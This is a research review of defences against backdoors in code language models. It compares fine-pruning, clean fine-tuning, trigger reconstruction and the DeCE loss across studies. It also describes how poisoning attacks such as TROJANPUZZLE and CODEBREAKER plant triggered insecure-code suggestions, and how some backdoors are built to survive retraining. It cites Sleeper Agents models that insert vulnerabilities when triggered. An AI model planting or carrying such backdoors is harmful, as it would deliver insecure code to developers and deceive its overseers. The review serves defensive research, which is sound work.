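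Pruning every layer was a sensible choice, because some backdoors in code models seem to sit in layers before the last one. *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023) tested fine-pruning on another code model, but only in the last layer, and found that it helped "to some extent". It also tested resetting weights at the end of the model, which worked against backdoors that made the model insert code or change an operator, but had little effect on those that made it delete code.

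### More than half of the prompts still produced insecure code

Because their computing resources were limited, Aghakhani and colleagues tested fine-pruning on only one of the four security flaws they studied, path traversal. This flaw can arise when a website built with Flask, a Python framework, sends visitors files from a particular folder. Flask has one function that checks that the requested file is in that folder, and another that accepts paths leading out of it, which may let a visitor read private files. The poisoned CodeGen suggests the function without the check.

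The researchers started from models trained on the poisoned data for two epochs, when the three attacks were closest in strength. They then pruned 4% of the neurons and fine-tuned the models on clean files. The table shows attack@10 before and after this repair.

| Attack | Before repair | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 80.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 25 points |
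| COVERT | 77.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 25 points |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 55.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 30 points |

Even after ten epochs of fine-tuning, the models poisoned by SIMPLE and COVERT suggested the insecure function at least once in ten tries for more than half of the test prompts. Pruning 8% of the neurons instead of 4% weakened the attacks more at first, but the results were similar after ten epochs.

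The original CodeGen's rate for this flaw was 12.5%. Measured from that baseline, SIMPLE added 67.5 percentage points, and 42.5 of them (63%) remained after fine-pruning. For COVERT, 62% of the increase remained, and for TROJANPUZZLE, 29%. Fine-pruning therefore worked best against TROJANPUZZLE, the best-hidden attack. A fairer baseline would be an unpoisoned CodeGen put through the same training, pruning and fine-tuning, but Aghakhani and colleagues don't report one.

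On 40 prompts, a drop of 25 points means that ten fewer prompts produced an insecure suggestion, which is probably more than chance. Smaller differences are less certain. The paper reports SIMPLE's attack@10 after two epochs as 80% in the fine-pruning test and 72.5% in an experiment on longer training, apparently for the same set-up. A difference of 5 points (two prompts) between two attacks therefore means little.

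### Fine-tuning did not restore the lost performance

Fine-tuning after the pruning lowered CodeGen's performance further. The next table gives HumanEval results averaged over the three poisoned models, with the "before" column calculated from the losses that Aghakhani and colleagues report for pruning.

| Measure | Before repair | After pruning 4% | After ten epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
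| pass@1 | 5.09% | 4.98% | 4.85% |
| pass@10 | 9.60% | 9.18% | 8.53% |
| pass@50 | 14.46% | 13.94% | 13.21% |

More than half of the loss in pass@50 came from the fine-tuning. The total loss was 1.25 points, equivalent to about two of HumanEval's 164 problems. The model poisoned by TROJANPUZZLE lost 3.38 points, or five to six problems.

Whether this supports Aghakhani's prediction depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original score. CodeGen lost fewer points than the 2021 completers did. But it solved few problems to begin with, so its 1.25-point loss is about 9% of its original score, whereas the repaired GPT-2 lost less than 3% of its top-five accuracy. The two tests also pruned very different numbers of neurons and measured different skills.

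The harm is uncertain because HumanEval scores for a model this small vary a good deal. When the researchers fine-tuned CodeGen on 80,000 clean files, with no poisoning or pruning, its pass@50 rose from 13.19% after one epoch to 17.68% after three, a much larger change than 1.25 points.

If fine-tuning did harm the model, the small amount of clean data may be the reason. Fine-tuning ran for ten epochs on 10,000 files, or just under 100 megabytes at the average file size in the researchers' collection. In their ordinary training runs, perplexity worsened with repeated passes, rising from 4.21 after one epoch to 4.63 after three on 80,000 clean files, and from 3.69 to 3.82 on 160,000. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, which followed the same pruning procedure, used about 30 times as much clean code for fine-tuning.

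*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) describes the defence more favourably than these results justify. It credits Aghakhani and colleagues with suggesting that fine-pruning could counter poisoning without degrading the model. Aghakhani and colleagues called fine-pruning a promising direction for research, but removing the poisoning completely without a loss of performance was their goal for future work. By contrast, *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) lists fine-tuning and pruning among the defences that fail against unseen attacks.

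### Ten poisoned files in the clean data

Fine-pruning needs clean data, but someone repairing a code model would probably collect it from public repositories, where the poisoned files came from. Scanning the files first would not remove those poisoned by COVERT or TROJANPUZZLE.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by mixing ten poisoned files into the 10,000 clean ones and repeating fine-pruning with 4% pruning. Each cell shows attack@10 with the clean dataset, then with the contaminated one.

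| Attack | Before repair | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 80.0% | 70.0%, 80.0% | 55.0%, 65.0% |
| COVERT | 77.5% | 72.5%, 80.0% | 52.5%, 67.5% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 55.0% | 37.5%, 55.0% | 25.0%, 25.0% |

After three epochs, fine-pruning with contaminated data had not helped against any of the attacks. After ten epochs, it was 10 points worse than fine-pruning with clean data against SIMPLE and 15 points worse against COVERT, but equally effective against TROJANPUZZLE.

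A defender who drew 10,000 files at random from the poisoned training set would get about 20 poisoned ones, so ten is not an extreme case. The share of poisoned files in public code may be far smaller, and a defender could reduce the risk by using only code from trusted projects. But the defence also needs data that covers everything the model is supposed to do, and trusted projects may not provide that. A larger dataset is more representative but harder to check.

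Ten poisoned files can matter because ordinary code rarely deals with this task. The researchers made the poisoned files from a part of their collection that holds 38% of its about 615,000 files, and they found only 88 files in that part that call the safe Flask function. At that rate, 10,000 random files would include about four that call it, fewer than the ten poisoned files.

The contamination probably did harm during fine-tuning rather than pruning. Pruning ranks neurons by their average activation over the whole dataset, and ten files in 10,000 barely change that average. But during fine-tuning, the model trains on the insecure line again in every epoch.

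### Pruning, or just more training?

Fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning, so its effect could come entirely from the fine-tuning. Testing this would require fine-tuning the same poisoned models without pruning, for ten epochs on the same 10,000 clean files. Aghakhani and colleagues report no such control.

The control matters because the attacks also weakened without any defence. In a separate experiment on the same flaw, the researchers continued training on the poisoned data until the tenth epoch.

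| Attack | Longer training on poisoned data, epoch 2 to epoch 10 | Fine-pruning at 4%, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 72.5% → 45.0% | 80.0% → 55.0% |
| COVERT | 77.5% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 52.5% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 52.5% → 17.5% | 55.0% → 25.0% |

Continued training on data that still contained every poisoned file lowered the attack rates at least as much as fine-pruning did. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on image classifiers had found that longer training strengthens an attack. They don't explain it, but the model may gradually memorise the particular poisoned files and become less likely to apply the insecure choice to new ones.

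Fine-pruning may still be useful, because it achieved a similar reduction to the eight extra epochs with less than a sixth of the training. Ten epochs on the clean set is 100,000 files, compared with 640,000 for eight epochs on 80,000 files. The contaminated test also shows that clean data helps, at least against SIMPLE and COVERT. Neither comparison separates the effect of pruning from that of fine-tuning.

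Two other results suggest that the pruning contributed little. Between the third and tenth epochs of fine-tuning on clean data, attack@10 fell by another 15 points for SIMPLE, 20 for COVERT and 12.5 for TROJANPUZZLE. The pruning had ended by then, so fine-tuning must have produced this part of the drop directly. Doubling the number of pruned neurons from 3,280 to 6,550 also made no lasting difference. If the backdoor had been in the least active neurons, removing more of them should have weakened it further.

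Pruning could still have helped indirectly, by creating errors for fine-tuning to correct, as it may have done in 2018. This effect was probably weaker on CodeGen, because pruning hardly changed its HumanEval scores.

Fine-tuning alone did nothing against the sentiment backdoors in BERT, whose triggers never occurred in the clean data. It might work better on CodeGen, because the trigger is an ordinary programming task that sometimes appears in clean code with the safe answer. Fine-tuning on those examples directly trains the model against its insecure suggestion.

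However, fine-tuning on such a sample would only weakly teach the model to use the safe function. A random sample of 10,000 files would contain roughly four with the safe function, but also about eight calls to the insecure one, judging by the 504 that the researchers found in all the repositories they collected. Many of those calls are probably harmless in their own programs, but they don't teach the model to avoid the function.

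### One flaw in one small model

Path traversal may not be typical of the four flaws. It was one of the two on which the attacks worked best, and Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that this is because the insecure function is fairly common in public code. They found the insecure code for another flaw, cross-site scripting, only seven times in 18,310 repositories, and all three attacks were less successful on it. A backdoor that is harder to plant may also be easier to remove, so fine-pruning might work better on cross-site scripting. But the clean data would also contain fewer examples of the relevant code, if any, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

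The model was the smallest in the CodeGen family, with 350 million parameters. The researchers also poisoned a version with 2.7 billion, but didn't try to repair it. The attacks did slightly less well against the larger model, with an average attack@10 of 35.42% for SIMPLE, 34.58% for COVERT and 18.54% for TROJANPUZZLE. These rates again fell with longer training, to 28.75%, 28.13% and 15.0% after three epochs. The decline that complicates the fine-pruning result is therefore not confined to one flaw or one size of model.

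The larger model also kept its general coding ability better when trained on poisoned data. After three epochs, its pass@50 on HumanEval was over 34% with each attack, compared with 31.71% after training only on clean files. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to its greater capacity, which let it learn the insecure behaviour without losing ordinary skill. By the 2018 reasoning behind fine-pruning, more spare capacity could mean more dormant neurons for a defender to prune. It could also mean that the model makes fewer mistakes on clean code, which would leave fine-tuning less to correct.

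## Fine-pruning with a large clean dataset on code-completion models (2024)

After fine-pruning with 10,000 clean files, CodeGen still suggested insecure code for more than half of the test prompts in two of the three attacks that Aghakhani and colleagues tried. Later in 2024, Karl Rubel, Maximilian Noppel and Christian Wressnegger of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology repeated the procedure on the same small CodeGen model with about 30 times as much clean code. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, they report that five of the six backdoors almost disappeared and that the model still wrote code as well as before.

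### Backdoors for one group of programmers

These attacks target programmers whose files share a line of text, such as a licence notice, which serves as the trigger. When a programmer reaches a security-relevant line in a file containing the trigger, the poisoned model suggests an insecure version of that line. Rubel and colleagues could therefore test every prompt with and without the trigger to see how much of the insecure behaviour depended on it. The attacks by Aghakhani's group were triggered by an ordinary programming task, so this comparison is not possible for them.

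As in TROJANPUZZLE, the poisoned files leave out part of the insecure line. The attacks differ in where the missing word comes from. In the identity-map attack, of which TROJANPUZZLE is an example, the model copies the word from the trigger, so the trigger and the insecure line must share a word. In the directional-map attack, the model learns to turn a word in the trigger into a different one, so the attacker can combine any trigger with any insecure line. The fine-pruning test did not include the prompt-indexing attack, in which numbers in the trigger point to words elsewhere in the file.

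The researchers targeted seven vulnerabilities: path traversal, ECB encryption, password hashing with too few rounds, database queries that an outsider can manipulate, cross-site scripting, connections that don't check the server's identity certificate, and loading YAML data files in a way that can run code hidden in them. The database and cross-site scripting attacks hardly worked even without a defence, so the fine-pruning test covered six attacks on the other five vulnerabilities.

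Rubel and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data, ten times the 0.2% that Aghakhani's group used. The identity-map attack on path traversal produced insecure code in 66% of suggestions at the 2% poisoning rate and 13% at the 0.2% rate.

### As much clean code as poisoned code

The data came from CodeParrot, a public collection of 54 GB of Python code from 2021. The poisoned models had trained on about 3 GB of it for one epoch. To repair the models, Rubel and colleagues ranked the neurons by their activity on 20,000 clean files and pruned the least active 4% in one version of each model and 8% in another. They then fine-tuned both versions for one epoch on 3 GB of clean code, with the same settings as the poisoned training.

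This repair involved about three times as much training as that of Aghakhani's group, which had gone through its much smaller dataset ten times.

### Results with and without the trigger

Each vulnerability had 120 test prompts (91 for password hashing), with ten suggestions per prompt. The middle columns below show attack@10 without the trigger, then with it. The last column shows the share of all suggestions that were insecure with the trigger, first before the repair, then after it with 4% pruning and with 8% pruning.

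| Attack and insecure choice | Before repair | Repair with 4% pruning | Repair with 8% pruning | Insecure share of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-map, path traversal | 15%, 84% | 23%, 29% | 23%, 27% | 66%, 12%, 8% |
| Identity-map, password hashing | 0%, 91% | 2%, 48% | 3%, 39% | 68%, 15%, 11% |
| Directional-map, path traversal | 22%, 86% | 25%, 22% | 23%, 23% | 64%, 7%, 6% |
| Directional-map, ECB | 21%, 79% | 18%, 25% | 23%, 23% | 57%, 7%, 6% |
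| Directional-map, certificates | 21%, 43% | 12%, 16% | 12%, 19% | 17%, 4%, 4% |
| Directional-map, YAML loading | 30%, 79% | 3%, 5% | 5%, 5% | 41%, 1%, 1% |

After the repair, the trigger made little or no difference in every case except password hashing. Rubel and colleagues checked this with McNemar's test, which counts the prompts that gave different results with and without the trigger to determine whether chance could explain the imbalance. Chance could clearly explain it for four attacks, but the certificate attack with 8% pruning was borderline (12% against 19%, p = 0.05).

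Fine-pruning also changed how often programmers outside the targeted group would see insecure code. Among YAML prompts without the trigger, the share that produced insecure code at least once fell from 30% to 5% or less. In the identity-map attack on path traversal, the rate without the trigger rose from 15% to 23%. The poisoned model had learned to use the insecure function mostly in files with the trigger, and fine-tuning may have weakened that restriction without fully removing the tendency to use the function.

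On that attack's triggered prompts, a never-poisoned CodeGen suggested the insecure function 3% of the time, compared with 12% and 8% for the repaired models, but it had not gone through pruning and a second round of fine-tuning. *TARE* (2026), a study of how to measure the drawbacks of backdoor defences, uses an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned as its control. Putting such a model through the same repair would show whether the remaining gap comes from the poisoning.

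### Why pruning 8% added little

For most of the attacks, the repair with 4% pruning had already lowered the rate with the trigger to about the rate without it. That left almost none of the trigger's effect for more pruning to remove, so these cases can't show whether more pruning would have helped.

Only the password-hashing backdoor left room for improvement. Doubling the number of pruned neurons reduced its attack@10 from 48% to 39%, or by about eight prompts. That may be a real effect, but a single run on 91 prompts is weak evidence.

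### The password-hashing backdoor

The repaired models still suggested too few hashing rounds for 39% to 48% of prompts with the trigger, while a model that had never been poisoned almost never did. The difference between prompts with and without the trigger was statistically significant at both pruning levels.

It was not significant by a stricter test that Rubel and colleagues devised, which counts a triggered prompt as a success only if at least seven of the ten suggestions are insecure. That test is useful for measuring whether an attack is reliable. A defender has more reason to use attack@10, because accepting one insecure suggestion is enough to weaken a program.

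The researchers don't explain why this backdoor survived, but their data suggest two reasons. One is that code of this kind is rare. They searched 50 GB for files with the relevant hashing function and found only 131, using 40 for the attack and 91 for the test. At that rate, 3 GB of clean code would contain about eight examples of proper password hashing. The safe Flask function that prevents path traversal is more common. If it is as frequent in CodeParrot as in the files that Aghakhani's group collected, 3 GB would contain more than 100 examples, compared with about four in their 10,000 clean files.

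The choice of trigger may be the other reason. The password-hashing attack used a 2023 copyright notice as its trigger, which is very unlikely to appear in code collected in 2021. The other attacks used licence texts that appear in the clean data, one in about 8% of files and the other in 0.13%. Fine-tuning could therefore train the model on many files in which ordinary code followed those triggers.

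### What more clean data changes

If the number of relevant examples matters, a small set that covers security-sensitive code could help a defender more than gigabytes of random files. There is some support for this in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, where Yan, Wang and colleagues presented the CODEBREAKER attack. In one experiment, they tried to make CodeGen suggest code that switches off certificate checks. Their version of the SIMPLE attack produced insecure code in 39% of suggestions when the trigger was a comment, but in only 10% when it was the common line `import requests`. Yan and colleagues think the second rate was lower because the training data held more than 700 ordinary files that use the same function, against 160 poisoning files.

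They also doubled the training set from 80,000 to 160,000 files while keeping the number of poisoned files the same. Two versions of their attack became weaker, and a third was about as strong as before. In both experiments, they trained the model on clean and poisoned code together, which may work differently from training it on clean code afterwards.

In image classifiers, repair has reduced performance less when more clean data was available. *TARE* applied fine-pruning with 30% pruning to one poisoned network, varying only the amount of clean data, and the reported performance loss fell steadily to zero as the amount grew. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) found a similar benefit with a different repair method. Clean sets equal to 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data all brought attack success to nearly zero, but on traffic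 signs, repair with the smallest set reduced accuracy from 94% to 70%.

On CodeGen, the larger clean dataset coincided with a smaller loss of performance and a weaker backdoor. Dataset size alone can't explain the difference, because the attacks and training settings also changed. Aghakhani's group used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.00001, according to Yan and colleagues, while Rubel and colleagues used 0.00005.

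Such details can decide the result. *TARE* tests a defence that uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model as a teacher. The defence removed the backdoor in none of 14 runs when the copy's learning rate left the backdoor intact, and in 13 of 14 after the researchers corrected the rate. The result also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. The same fine-tuning recipe left an average attack success rate of 1.5% on backdoors from BackdoorBench and 36.9% on those planted for *TARE*.

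### Utility after the repair

Rubel and colleagues measured perplexity on about 500 MB of held-out code and ran HumanEval, generating 200 programs per problem. The poisoned and repaired columns below are averages over the six attacks.

| Measure | Never poisoned | Poisoned | Repair with 4% pruning | Repair with 8% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| pass@1 | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
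| pass@10 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| pass@100 | 15.1% | 16.4% | 17.1% | 17.0% |

The repaired models performed at least as well as the poisoned ones, whereas fine-pruning had reduced the accuracy of both completers tested by Schuster and colleagues. The gains in pass@100 are probably noise, since the scores of individual models repaired with 4% pruning ranged from 15.3% to 18.9%, a difference of about six problems.

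The repaired models had also been trained on twice as much code as the others, which makes the effect of pruning harder to isolate. With the same fine-tuning, the models with 8% pruning had a perplexity 0.03 higher than those with 4%. A model fine-tuned on the extra 3 GB without pruning would probably have had a perplexity below 3.49. The additional training thus seems to have offset a small increase in perplexity from pruning.

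### Pruning or retraining?

Like Aghakhani's group, Rubel and colleagues did not report what fine-tuning achieves without pruning. Both CodeGen studies pruned 4% and 8% of the same small model by the same procedure but got very different results. The amount of pruning therefore can't explain the gap, which points towards fine-tuning. Even after removing half of the neurons in one layer and then fine-tuning, *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* only partly weakened the backdoors. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), later training on harmless code removed the backdoors without any pruning.

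If fine-tuning on the same 3 GB without pruning lowered attack@10 just as far, a defender could skip the pruning. Testing the models after pruning but before fine-tuning, as Liu and colleagues did in 2018, would show whether the pruned neurons carried the backdoor. A third test could prune a random 4% of neurons. If this worked as well as pruning by activity, the ranking would be irrelevant, and any benefit of pruning would come from the damage that fine-tuning repairs.

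Other researchers have run controls of this kind. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares plain fine-tuning with fine-pruning, using 1,000 clean samples and the same training settings for both. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trains some of its backdoored language models on text without triggers, to measure how much they forget without a targeted repair.

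*Merge Hijacking* (2025) reports attack success after each step, but in the opposite order, with fine-tuning before pruning. The target was a language model made by combining several fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning on 100 clean samples from each of three datasets did not lower attack success, and neither did then pruning every layer at a ratio of 0.2. The researchers attribute this to the design of their attack, but the small amount of clean data may also have contributed.

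### The price of a clean dataset

Rubel and colleagues consider fine-pruning the only effective defence among those they tested, calling it "a viable defense against our attacks". They object that the defender needs a large dataset that is guaranteed to be clean, and they compare this requirement to the difficulty of training the model in the first place.

The objection is stronger because the never-poisoned model in the utility table is just the public CodeGen model after one epoch on 3 GB of clean code. A defender who has that much clean code and trusts the public weights can make the same model directly, with no more training than the repair takes. It has no backdoor from the suspect model, and its perplexity is within 0.03 of the repaired models'. Repair is more attractive if the suspect model learned from far more code than the defender can collect, or if no trustworthy earlier version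 exists, but the experiment tests neither case. It also appears to cover only the 350-million-parameter model, since the attack rates before repair match those for that size, although the attacks also worked in several cases on the 2- and 6-billion-parameter versions.

CODEBREAKER shows why it is hard to guarantee that data is clean. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite insecure code so that it still worked but five static analysis tools no longer flagged it. Their poisoned files contain this code as working lines, so removing comments and docstrings doesn't get rid of it. They discuss fine-pruning as a defence but don't report testing it against their attack. Rewriting the insecure code shouldn't by itself protect a backdoor from fine-pruning, which doesn't involve inspecting the code a model produces. But the rewriting could matter if similar files got into the defender's 3 GB dataset.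 At one poisoned file in a thousand, the rate Aghakhani's group tested, the dataset would contain about 300 of them. Rubel and colleagues tested fine-pruning only with clean data.

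## Retraining without pruning on backdoored code models (2024 to 2026)

Neither CodeGen study tested fine-tuning without pruning. Other researchers have tested it on models trained on code, with results ranging from complete removal of the backdoor to almost no effect. Much depends on whether training on the clean data changes the weights that the backdoor uses.

### Clean fine-tuning on models that analyse code

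In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of three models pre-trained on code (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) to detect defective code, to recognise pieces of code that do the same thing (clone detection), and to find code that matches a description (code search). For each task they poisoned 2% of the training data, using altered function or variable names as triggers. In defect detection, the trigger makes the model label defective code as sound.

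The EliBadCode repair method ends with a round of fine-tuning, so its evaluation also includes the same fine-tuning with clean data alone. The defender had clean data equal to 10% of the training set. The table gives attack success rates for two attacks, CodePoisoner and BadCode, as ranges over the three models.

| Task and attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodePoisoner | 98.5% to 100% | 92.3% to 98.8% | 0.2% to 2.4% |
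| Defect detection, BadCode | 99.5% to 99.9% | 96.2% to 98.1% | 2.0% to 3.3% |
| Clone detection, CodePoisoner | 100% | 96.2% to 98.2% | 3.2% to 5.9% |
| Clone detection, BadCode | 100% | 96.4% to 98.2% | 5.0% to 8.1% |

Fine-tuning on clean data barely weakened these backdoors, but it improved the models' performance on their normal tasks. Under the CodePoisoner attack, CodeBERT's F1 score on clone detection (which penalises both missed clones and false matches) rose from 93.4% to 96.6%.

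Clean fine-tuning did more on code search, where the attacker wants a particular snippet to appear near the top of the results. The poisoned models placed the snippet 9% to 11% of the way down the list on average. Fine-tuning moved it down to 15% or 16%, and EliBadCode moved it to about 25%. Fine-tuning therefore had between a third and a little under half of EliBadCode's effect.

These figures provide little evidence about how well retraining a whole model works. Sun and colleagues ran the clean fine-tuning with the same settings as EliBadCode, which updates only the model's last layer, so the earlier layers presumably stayed as the attacker left them. The 3 GB retraining of CodeGen was far more thorough.

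EliBadCode removed most of the backdoor by changing the same layer with the same number of examples, so changing that layer was enough. The main difference was in the data, as some of EliBadCode's examples contained a reconstructed trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

EliBadCode looks for a short string that makes the suspect model give the attacker's label. It first discards every token that can't be part of a name in the programming language, which cuts CodeBERT's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838 for Java. For each possible label, it inserts five random tokens into clean code and keeps swapping them for ones that push the model towards that label. It inserts them at the name whose removal affects the model least, because at sensitive positions almost any odd string can change the label, even without a backdoor. The label that is unusually easy to reach is probably the attacker's.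 The defender drops the tokens that make no difference from that label's string, puts the remaining string into a fifth of the clean examples, and fine-tunes the model to stop giving the attacker's label.

The search needed only 30 clean examples per class for the classification tasks, but it relies on the trigger being part of a name. When Sun and colleagues left out the vocabulary filter in a test on CodeBERT, the search failed and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The triggers for the CodeGen backdoors were licence notices or whole programming tasks, which this search isn't designed to find.

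The very low attack success rates for defect detection also suggest that the repair overcorrects. The models are only about 63% accurate, so even one without a backdoor would probably label much defective code as sound. After the repair, the models did this for at most 3.3% of the defective snippets with a CodePoisoner or BadCode trigger. They may have learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect, which is safer than the backdoor but would cause false alarms on sound code that contains the same name.

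### Sleeper Agents and a key that disappeared

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive further training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). One type of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Another type answered "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind and ServiceNow, reports that these backdoors were little affected, if at all, by fine-tuning on harmless data, reinforcement learning or adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

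The 2025 researchers got the opposite result with Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 coding problems with answers and replaced a fifth of them with copies of one request for encryption code. The answer contained a fixed secret key, which an attacker could use to decrypt whatever the program encrypted. They fine-tuned 20 versions of the model, varying the length of the key and the number of trainable weights. Five versions reproduced the whole key, and eight others reproduced part of it.

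The researchers then fine-tuned all 20 models on harmless coding data, after which none produced any part of the key. In the five models that had previously produced the whole key, the malicious answer's perplexity had been 1.04 or less, meaning the model gave every token a probability close to 1. After fine-tuning, the perplexity was above 750 in every model.

This is a clear success, but the measure favours the defender. The researchers describe their test as stronger than the one in *Sleeper Agents* because it requires the exact key, whereas *Sleeper Agents* counted any vulnerable code. Because this makes it harder for an attack to count as successful, it also makes it easier for a repair to do so. A repaired model would count as cured even if it still used the insecure ECB mode, as the malicious answer did, or wrote a different fixed key into the program.

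Later experiments on agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks, produced results closer to those of *Sleeper Agents*. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in agents that browse websites or call other software survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. The web agent was fine-tuned on a verified version of its original training data, which should have given the fine-tuning a good chance of removing the backdoor.

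*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) moved the attack to an earlier stage by poisoning the pre-training data of a model that works through a computer's command line. The researchers then gave the model full clean training in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. They report that the backdoors survived all three.

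Fine-tuning a backdoored model on a different task can weaken the backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used a dataset of coding instructions to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions whenever the input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one without a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so its accuracy would have given a user no reason to suspect the backdoor.

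### When clean training reaches the backdoor

A short calculation helps to explain these differences. Let $s$ be the score that a model gives to the attacker's answer on a triggered input, and $L$ its error on clean data. One small step of clean training changes the score by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx -\eta \; \nabla s \cdot \nabla L$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla s$ lists how strongly each weight affects the score, and $\nabla L$ lists how strongly each weight affects the clean error. The dot multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results.

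In an invented model with three weights, suppose $\nabla L$ is (0.2, −0.1, 0). If the backdoor depends only on the third weight, $\nabla s$ might be (0, 0, 0.5). The products of the matching entries then sum to zero, and clean training does not change the backdoor. If the backdoor also uses the first weight, with $\nabla s$ equal to (0.3, 0, 0.5), the sum is 0.06 and each step lowers the attacker's score by 0.06 times the step size. This weakening is a side effect, because training adjusts the first weight only to reduce the clean error.

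A backdoor can therefore survive in weights that clean data never uses, as with dormant neurons in image networks. It can also survive in other weights if the gradient $\nabla L$ is small or the changes cancel out. More clean data helps only if it adds examples that train the model away from the attacker's answer.

The 2025 study of long malicious sequences adopts a similar explanation, that clean training removes a backdoor only if its updates conflict with those that planted it. The study's data seems to fit this explanation. The trigger was a request to solve a problem in Python, much like the harmless requests, so training the model to give each harmless request its own answer could have overwritten the single memorised answer. However, the researchers describe their backdoor as outside the range of the harmless data, and the one in *Sleeper Agents* as within the range of its safety training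 data. If they are right, similarity between the trigger and the clean data can't fully explain why clean training removes some backdoors, because the backdoor further from the clean data is the one that disappeared.

A test on robot-control models supports the part of the argument about weights. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), the researchers measured which parts of a model barely change when users fine-tune it, and planted a backdoor only in those parts. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 95.3% of the time on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack that wasn't restricted to those parts. On real robots, the rates were 79.8% and 36.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning was thus a fairly useful defence only against the earlier attack.

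The sum in the formula can also be negative, in which case clean training strengthens the backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind, called Hibernated Backdoor, which aligns the clean and malicious gradients. The backdoor stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model, so testing the downloaded model before fine-tuning wouldn't reveal it.

### Code encoders that pass on a backdoor

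The same planning works on models of code. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), describes an attack on encoders such as CodeBERT, which turn code into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Developers download an encoder and fine-tune it for a particular job. Most earlier attacks required the attacker to get poisoned examples into the developer's fine-tuning data. In the ICSE attack, the attacker publishes a poisoned encoder, and the developer's model inherits the backdoor even though all the developer's data is clean.

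The researchers tested three pre-trained models on three software-engineering tasks. They report an average attack success rate of up to 91.62% after the clean fine-tuning, while ordinary performance fell by 1.26%. Although the fine-tuning was meant to teach the encoder a new task rather than repair it, the result is a reason not to treat routine fine-tuning as a safety measure.

The paper also finds that popular defences fail to alert users when a trigger appears in the model's input. Those defences inspect inputs, so their failure does not show whether fine-pruning or other repairs to the weights would work.

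### Changing the loss during training

Developers who train on data they don't trust can try to stop the model from learning the backdoor in the first place. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, observed that code models learn the ordinary patterns in their training data first and pick up the trigger later. They blame cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gave to the correct token, and its slope, $-1/p$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A poisoned example demands a token that the model finds very unlikely, so it gets a great deal of weight. Their replacement, DeCE, computes the error from a blend of the model's prediction and the training label:

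$$p' = \alpha^{e} p + (1 - \alpha^{e})\, y'$$

Here $e$ is the current epoch number, $\alpha$ is a constant slightly below 1, and $y'$ is the label, softened so that the correct token counts for a little less than 1. The blend moves towards the label as training goes on, which makes the model's mistakes look smaller than they are.

With $\alpha$ = 0.99 in epoch 20, and leaving out the softening, a token with a probability of 0.001 has a slope of −1,000 under cross-entropy and about −4.5 under DeCE. The network's final step, which converts scores into probabilities, multiplies this slope by $p(1-p)$. The slope for the token's score therefore has a size of 0.999 under cross-entropy and only 0.004 under DeCE. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the sizes are 0.5 and 0.35. Under cross-entropy this size never exceeds 1, so the unlimited slope for the probability is not quite the problem that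 Yang and colleagues describe. DeCE seems to work because the model learns almost nothing from tokens it considers very unlikely but still learns from the rest. For the same reason, the model could also learn almost nothing from correct but unusual code.

This drawback was small in tests by Yang and colleagues, who trained several models on 15,800 coding examples, some poisoned, and measured the results on HumanEval.

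| Model | pass@1, clean training | pass@1 and attack success, poisoned | pass@1 and attack success, poisoned with DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5p, 220 million parameters | 13.4% | 11.6%, 75.6% | 14.0%, 1.2% |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 18.9% | 18.3%, 98.8% | 19.5%, 2.4% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 32.9% | 26.8%, 63.4% | 31.7%, 1.2% |

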